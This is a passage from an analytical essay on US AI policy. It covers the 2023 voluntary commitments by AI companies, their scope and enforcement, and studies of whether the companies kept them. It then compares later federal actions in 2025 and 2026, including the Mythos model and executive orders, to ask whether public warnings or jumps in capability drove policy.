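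OpenAI went further and suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the capability of the best models grows each year. The commitments contain no such limit either. It would have been hard for seven American companies to arrange, since OpenAI had imagined an international agency backing it. OpenAI's leaders also rejected a halt, arguing that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might fail.

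The seven companies were competitors and could sign only what all of them accepted, so the text is vaguest where they disagreed. Ee and O'Brien note that Meta had let people download some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant to do so. The companies promised to release weights "only when intended", which lets each company decide for itself whether to release them. They also did not say how a bad red-teaming result should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger, publish a description of it and release the model anyway without clearly breaking the commitments.

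### Which models the pledges covered

A clause near the top of the July text also limits the pledges that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". OpenAI's copy gives examples of the models a new one had to surpass: GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

Five of the eight pledges refer to models or systems "within scope" or "in scope". They cover red-teaming, model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, marking AI-made content and public reports. For these five, the clause exempted every model already on the market, as well as new models that only matched the best existing ones. Amazon or Inflection could have trained and released a model exactly as powerful as GPT-4 without having to red-team it or publish a report on it. The clause gives no method for judging whether one model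 is "overall" more powerful than another.

The commitments allowed companies to keep training stronger models. The commitment to red-team applied to "major public releases", so it did not delay training runs or cover models that a company kept for its own use. Only the commitment to protect model weights applied before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told clients that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models.

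The pause letter had also set its threshold just above GPT-4, so the companies promised to test the same models that the campaigners wanted nobody to build. This similarity is weak evidence that the commitments borrowed from the letter. The companies had an obvious reason to exempt products they had already sold, and OpenAI's May proposal had distinguished existing systems, whose risks it compared with those of other internet technologies, from much more powerful future ones.

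Officials changed the clause on which models the pledges cover for the eight companies that joined in September. The September version, published by the White House, covers models more powerful than the company's own best existing model. Without the change, some of the newcomers might never have built anything the pledges covered. Suppose Stability AI, which makes image generators, built a model better than its previous best but weaker than DALL-E 2. The September wording would cover that model, but the July wording would not. The later companies therefore accepted a broader duty, at least on paper, than Amazon, Inflection or Meta had.

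### Executives who signed the extinction statement

At least five of the seven companies had a senior signatory to the extinction statement: the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Google DeepMind, and Kevin Scott of Microsoft. Scott jointly sponsored Microsoft's responsible AI programme, and the company thanked him when it announced its pledges. The statement came out when the companies had nearly used up the month that officials had given them.

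The people who negotiated the commitments were not always the ones who signed them. Pichai attended the May meeting for Google, but Maginative's *Top AI Companies Meet at White House, Commit to Voluntary Governance Measures* lists Kent Walker as the company's representative in July. It also lists Brad Smith for Microsoft and Nick Clegg for Meta. Of the executives at the May meeting, Altman and Amodei signed.

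The statement could have strengthened the government's hand. An executive who had just ranked AI with nuclear war would have found it hard to refuse to check whether his next model helps people build weapons. Jen Easterly, the cybersecurity official, used the statement this way the day after it appeared, challenging the signatories to act on it. Microsoft's promises on testing also seem to have grown during the talks. On 25 May it offered testers who were independent of its product teams but could still be its own employees. By 19 July it was promising that outside experts would test any new highly capable model it trained.

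That change is the best sign of added pressure after 30 May, but the statement is only one possible source of that pressure. Officials had been asking for outside tests since the beginning of May, and Obama was talking to industry leaders in June. Meta, whose leaders did not sign, accepted the same joint text as the other companies. If the signatures had given officials much leverage, the companies whose leaders signed should have conceded more than Meta did, or the text should contain promises that nobody had been willing to make in May, but there is little sign of either.

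Joanna Bryson and other critics suspected that the statement served the companies instead, by directing attention to future dangers and to rules that large developers could accept. OpenAI's proposal of 22 May fits this suspicion well. The company cited "the possibility of existential risk", asked for strict oversight of future systems, and judged society's likely approach to present ones adequate. The scope clause makes the same distinction between future and present systems. The Associated Press reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) that some experts and smaller competitors feared regulation would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because newcomers could not afford to comply.

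But the fear about newcomers applies to licensing, which Microsoft supported, and much less to the commitments, which bound only the companies that signed them. The pledges also cover bias, privacy and the protection of children, which an attempt to change the subject to distant dangers would have left out. And OpenAI had already made its full argument eight days before the statement. The statement may have brought that argument a wider audience, but OpenAI did not need the statement to raise the matter with the White House.

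The signatures probably made little difference to the text. The talks, the main offers and many of the practices came before the statement, which proposed no policy. Officials and executives met in private, so the statement may have come up and made agreement quicker or more comfortable. None of the companies' July announcements credits the statement, though companies would be unlikely to mention extinction when describing a success at the White House.

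### The complaint that the pledges were toothless

According to Politico's profile of Reed, some critics called the commitments toothless, and officials replied that they had done what was possible in a month. The Associated Press noted that the companies had not specified who would audit their technology or hold them to account. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, Reed's former employer, said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge".

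The officials' reply is only partly convincing. They gave the companies a month to produce ideas, but the announcement came eleven weeks after the meeting. Haste may explain why the text is vague, but not why it lacks a date for reporting back, since four of the companies had already agreed to update the White House on safety standards by the end of the year. The officials' better excuse is that Congress had passed no law on the subject, so they could get only what all seven companies would accept.

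The pledges did have one possible means of enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine advised that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, might treat a broken public promise as deceptive. But to win such a case, the commission would have to show what the company had promised, and it is hard to prove that a company has failed at "protecting children" or "empowering trust and safety teams".

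OpenAI saw the commitments as material for future laws. Anna Makanju, its vice president for global affairs, said when the company announced them that they added "specific and concrete practices" to the debate about legislation. In a later policy statement, OpenAI wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and asked for mandatory national rules. This request partly continued its earlier position, since it had wanted an international regulator for the most powerful systems since May 2023.

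### Whether the companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company red-teams its models internally, and scored 16 companies, the original 15 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. For each question and company, two researchers separately looked for evidence published by the company itself by the end of 2024. They agreed in 363 of the 480 cases (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest.

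The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent and Apple worst with 13. Results varied even more between pledges:

| Pledge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reports | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
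| Protection of model weights | 23% |

The highest score is inflated because companies that make no sound or pictures got a full score for marking them. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent. The lowest score is uncertain because Wang and colleagues count Palantir inconsistently. They give the score as 17 per cent in their summary, where Palantir gets zero, and 23 per cent in their results, where it gets full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk on the list.

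A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only the pledge on public reports required them to publish anything, and they have good reason not to describe how they guard their model weights. The researchers also scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, whether or not it was powerful enough to fall under the original scope clause.

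The ranking gives some evidence of who shaped the pledges. The four companies at the May meeting have the four highest scores, averaging 78 per cent. Amazon, Meta and Inflection, the rest of the July group, average 57 per cent, and the eight that joined in September average 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early companies' business practices fitted the commitments better. That would fit with the four having offered the White House a list of things they were already doing or planned to do. But they are also among the richest and most closely watched developers, with more staff to write reports, so they might have scored highest on any list of commitments.

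Whether a company's leader signed the extinction statement does not reliably predict its score. Inflection, whose chief executive signed, scored 37 per cent, while Meta scored 67. The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed any company's behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023.

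## A comparison with federal decisions after 2024

GPT-4 and the pause letter came eight days apart, so it is hard to tell from the timing which of them influenced the White House. Later events make the effects of warnings and new models a little easier to separate. In October 2025 campaigners asked for much more than a pause, but no startling new model had appeared to support their case, and the federal government did not restrict AI development. In April 2026 Anthropic launched a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, and within two months President Trump, who had revoked Biden's order, signed one of his own. This suggests that officials respond more to what a model can do than to petitions, but there are only a few cases to compare.

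### The revocation and its reasons

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed another order, which gave officials 180 days to write a new AI plan. PolicyRisk's *U.S. Ditches AI Rules to Stay Ahead in Tech Race* (2025) summarises the new order's aim as removing old rules that slowed innovation. The Information reports that at the signing Trump turned to David Sacks, a venture investor and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and asked, "That should take us to the forefront, right?" Sacks agreed: "We got to win." Trump later said that Biden had tried to "paralyze" the industry.

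A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. These objections treated rules as a handicap in a race. "Paralyze" overstates the effect of the reporting duty, which probably applied to hardly any model while it was in force and never stopped anyone from training one.

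The best AI models were more capable in January 2025, when Trump revoked the order, than when Biden signed it. Steady progress in AI was therefore not enough to make a new president keep his predecessor's rules.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published another open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and mentions extinction among the dangers.

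Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak signed, and each had already signed one or both of the 2023 warnings. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) also lists Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The institute had also tried to reach Trump's supporters, and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The institute's page later reported 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from another group's petition.

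Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that he wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in", but the government did not step in. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that, a week before the statement, Sacks had accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *AI #140*, a LessWrong commentary that supported the statement, credits Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, with asking some of the right questions about it.

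Federal policy then moved further from what the signatories wanted. That winter Trump signed an order against state AI laws (discussed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*). The order set up a group in the Justice Department to sue states over those laws. After the White House sent Congress its own proposals, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute accused officials of being "desperate to stop states from regulating AI" (*Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations*). The signatories' statement probably did not provoke any of this, because the administration had already tried to get Congress to block state laws earlier in 2025.

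Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64 per cent of Americans in the institute's poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. A campaign group's own poll may overstate support for its cause, but officials had at least some reason to think the demand was popular.

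The campaigners lacked a demonstration. O'Brien reports that mathematicians had recently ridiculed OpenAI because a researcher there claimed ChatGPT had solved open problems when it had only found existing solutions online. Some people also worried that AI was a financial bubble. But the statement's failure is weak evidence of how more modest requests would have fared, because banning a technology that did not yet exist would have been a very large step for any president, and this one had promised to do the opposite.

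### Mythos and the order of June 2026

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of safety concerns. Fortune reported on 10 April 2026 that an AI that had found 27-year-old security flaws had forced an emergency meeting with the heads of the main Wall Street firms. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" only that spring, so the government had no wish to flatter the company, and its reaction is better evidence that the model itself was alarming.

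Axios reported that by early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, and that it had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans. Company sources said they were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher rules.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, pressed harder than any other official. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was too slow to address the risks to critical infrastructure and the financial system. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) adds that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns about Mythos and banks. She did not usually deal with AI day to day, but on 6 May she made a public statement about AI and cyber security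 (Bloomberg Government, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026).

Much of this comes from anonymous officials who were competing for control, and some may have wanted Bessent to look far-sighted. But the dispute was about how fast to respond to Mythos and who should be in charge, which would have made little sense unless they thought the model mattered.

On 18 May more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, also issued a public warning, calling for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) predicted that such pressure would get harder for the White House to ignore. Trump was due to sign a voluntary version on 21 May but postponed it.

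Trump said he did not like "certain aspects" of the order. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) says he had reportedly taken calls from technology executives and from Sacks, who had left his post by then. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) attributes his decision to a fear of dulling America's technological edge. N2K CyberWire's *Changes to US AI policy landscape* (2026) also notes that he had just been to a summit in China, but does not establish whether it affected the decision.

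The order Trump signed on 2 June was weaker than the May draft. The draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the final text cut this to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities, according to the full text published by the White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any licensing requirement.

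Biden's order made companies report their training runs and test results but did not give the government access to the models. Trump's order offers that access but requires no reporting. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) therefore overstates the similarity when it says that Trump's framework "closely mirrors" Biden's.

The June order deals almost entirely with the danger that Mythos had demonstrated. It does not mention biological weapons, which the letter from Trump's allies had also warned about. In the same week, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic asked for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The order contains nothing like that either. An order driven by general alarm about AI would probably have covered more.

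The Commerce Department went further within two weeks. After Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily take down Mythos and another model, Fable. Axios said this "effectively" created a licensing regime. The government was again reacting to a private complaint about particular models.

### The accord of September 2026

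Public warnings may have mattered more that autumn. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Sloan and Jalonick, 2026) reported that in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for greater government oversight. Clark reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of the main Western laboratories had asked the government to help pace AI progress.

On 14 September, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). A week later he compared people who say "AI is going to kill us" with those who warn about climate change, and called the whole thing a hoax. "I will only encourage AI," he wrote in a post reproduced in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). *Trump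 renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he made much the same promise to the United Nations the next day.

On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed a safety accord with six AI companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding" (Roll Call, 2026, *Press Gaggle*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

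The "conspiracy" remark and the accord were only fifteen days apart, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) notes that calls for tighter guardrails were mounting. The warnings probably had some effect, since a president who thought no safeguards were needed had little other reason to hold a signing ceremony for them. He may have wanted to calm the public or to head off a law. Either way, the campaigners' pressure would have produced a visible response that did not meet their demands, and an attention effect in July 2023 would have looked the same. But this time the heads of the companies were giving the warnings themselves, and they could also offer Trump something to sign.

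### The four episodes side by side

| Episode | Public warning | Visible jump in capability | Officials already committed to acting | Companies' position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pause letter and extinction statement | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Yes: some staff since 2021, senior staff by spring | Several leaders asked for rules; seven companies negotiated pledges | Voluntary commitments, then an order with a reporting duty |
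| October 2025 | Call to prohibit superintelligence | No single model | No: officials wanted fewer rules | Tegmark invited chief executives but expected them to refuse | No federal restriction; an order against state AI laws |
| Spring 2026 | Letter from Trump's allies, after planning had begun | Mythos | Yes: Bessent, with support from Wiles | Cooperated, but some executives lobbied against the May draft | Voluntary government access to models |
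| September 2026 | Company heads and employees | Continued progress | Divided: the president publicly opposed limits | Leaders of three companies asked for oversight | Voluntary accord |

Every episode in the table included a public warning, so the presence of a warning can't explain why the results differed. The 2025 statement shows that a prominent warning is not enough. The table can't show whether a warning is necessary, because it has no episode without one. The closest to such an episode is spring 2026, when the White House was already planning its order before Trump's allies published their letter.

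Timing can also be misleading evidence of influence. Biden signed his order 222 days after the pause letter, and Trump signed his 223 days after the 2025 superintelligence statement. If the interval is enough to credit the pause letter with Biden's order, it is also enough to credit the superintelligence statement with Trump's. But it is hard to believe that the statement led to Trump's order, because his administration fought AI regulation in the meantime and changed course only after Mythos.

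A jump in capability fits the first three results better than a warning does. But so do committed officials and cooperative companies. With so few cases, an irrelevant factor can easily fit by luck. Suppose, for illustration, that five factors had no effect at all and that each was as likely to be present as absent in any episode. The probability that at least one of them would still match the pattern of action in 2023, inaction in 2025 and action in spring 2026 is:

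1 − (7/8)^5 ≈ 49%

The order of events in spring 2026 is therefore more informative than the table. Mythos came first, alarm about banks followed within days, and Bessent and Wiles then pushed for a response. Ben Yelin, a law and policy specialist on the CyberWire podcast, called Mythos the "game changer" and thought the administration might have put the matter off without it. The officials' commitment seems to have come at least partly from Mythos. Some of the officials involved in 2023 had been committed before GPT-4 existed, which would help to explain why Biden's order covered dangers that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had demonstrated.

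Capabilities and warnings also overlap. Anthropic was giving a warning when it withheld Mythos and cited safety as the reason, and Yelin thought it mattered that the industry was telling officials how dangerous the models were. The comparison may really be between a company's specific warning about a model it had built and outsiders' general warnings about future models. Officials seem to have found the specific kind more persuasive.

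There were other pressures in 2026. The Information reports that public opinion had turned against AI over jobs and electricity prices, and that hundreds of states, cities and counties had halted data centre construction. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, suggest that officials may also have worried about biological risks, or realised that companies and the military would be slow to adopt models they did not trust.

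Trump was hostile to AI rules, so his reaction to Mythos is fairly strong evidence that a new capability can prompt a White House to act. For the same reason, his indifference to the 2025 statement is weak evidence about the effect of warnings in general. Biden, whose staff already worried about powerful models, might have responded to the same statement.

### Whether 2023 prepared the ground for 2026

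The 2023 warnings may have influenced the 2026 order indirectly, if they contributed to policies or habits that lasted. The best candidate is the AI Safety Institute, which Gina Raimondo announced two days after Biden signed his order. The Trump administration kept it, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so officials already had an organization to work with in 2026. In May of that year the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the centre's director was holding technical meetings about the new policy.

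Companies had also grown used to outside testing. But some had begun it before the pause letter, so it is doubtful how much of the habit came from the commitments, let alone from the warnings.

In May 2026 Frazier and Rozenshtein proposed that the government again use the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for Biden's 2023 reporting duty, to survey the leading laboratories every quarter about their best models, including unreleased ones. The proposal was close to Biden's reporting duty, but Trump's order included no such survey. The order gave the National Security Agency the leading role in judging models and the Commerce Department only a consulting role.

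Trump's officials did not want to claim continuity with Biden's policy. In the opening section of the June order, they take credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints that the prior administration placed" on AI developers, and present security as a response to new capabilities. This is weak evidence that they owed nothing to the 2023 policies, because they were unlikely to credit Biden even if his institute had been indispensable. A stronger test would be whether the centre's staff used methods or contacts from the Biden years when they assessed Mythos. If they did, that would show a debt to Biden's policy, but it would still be uncertain how much of that policy came from the warnings.
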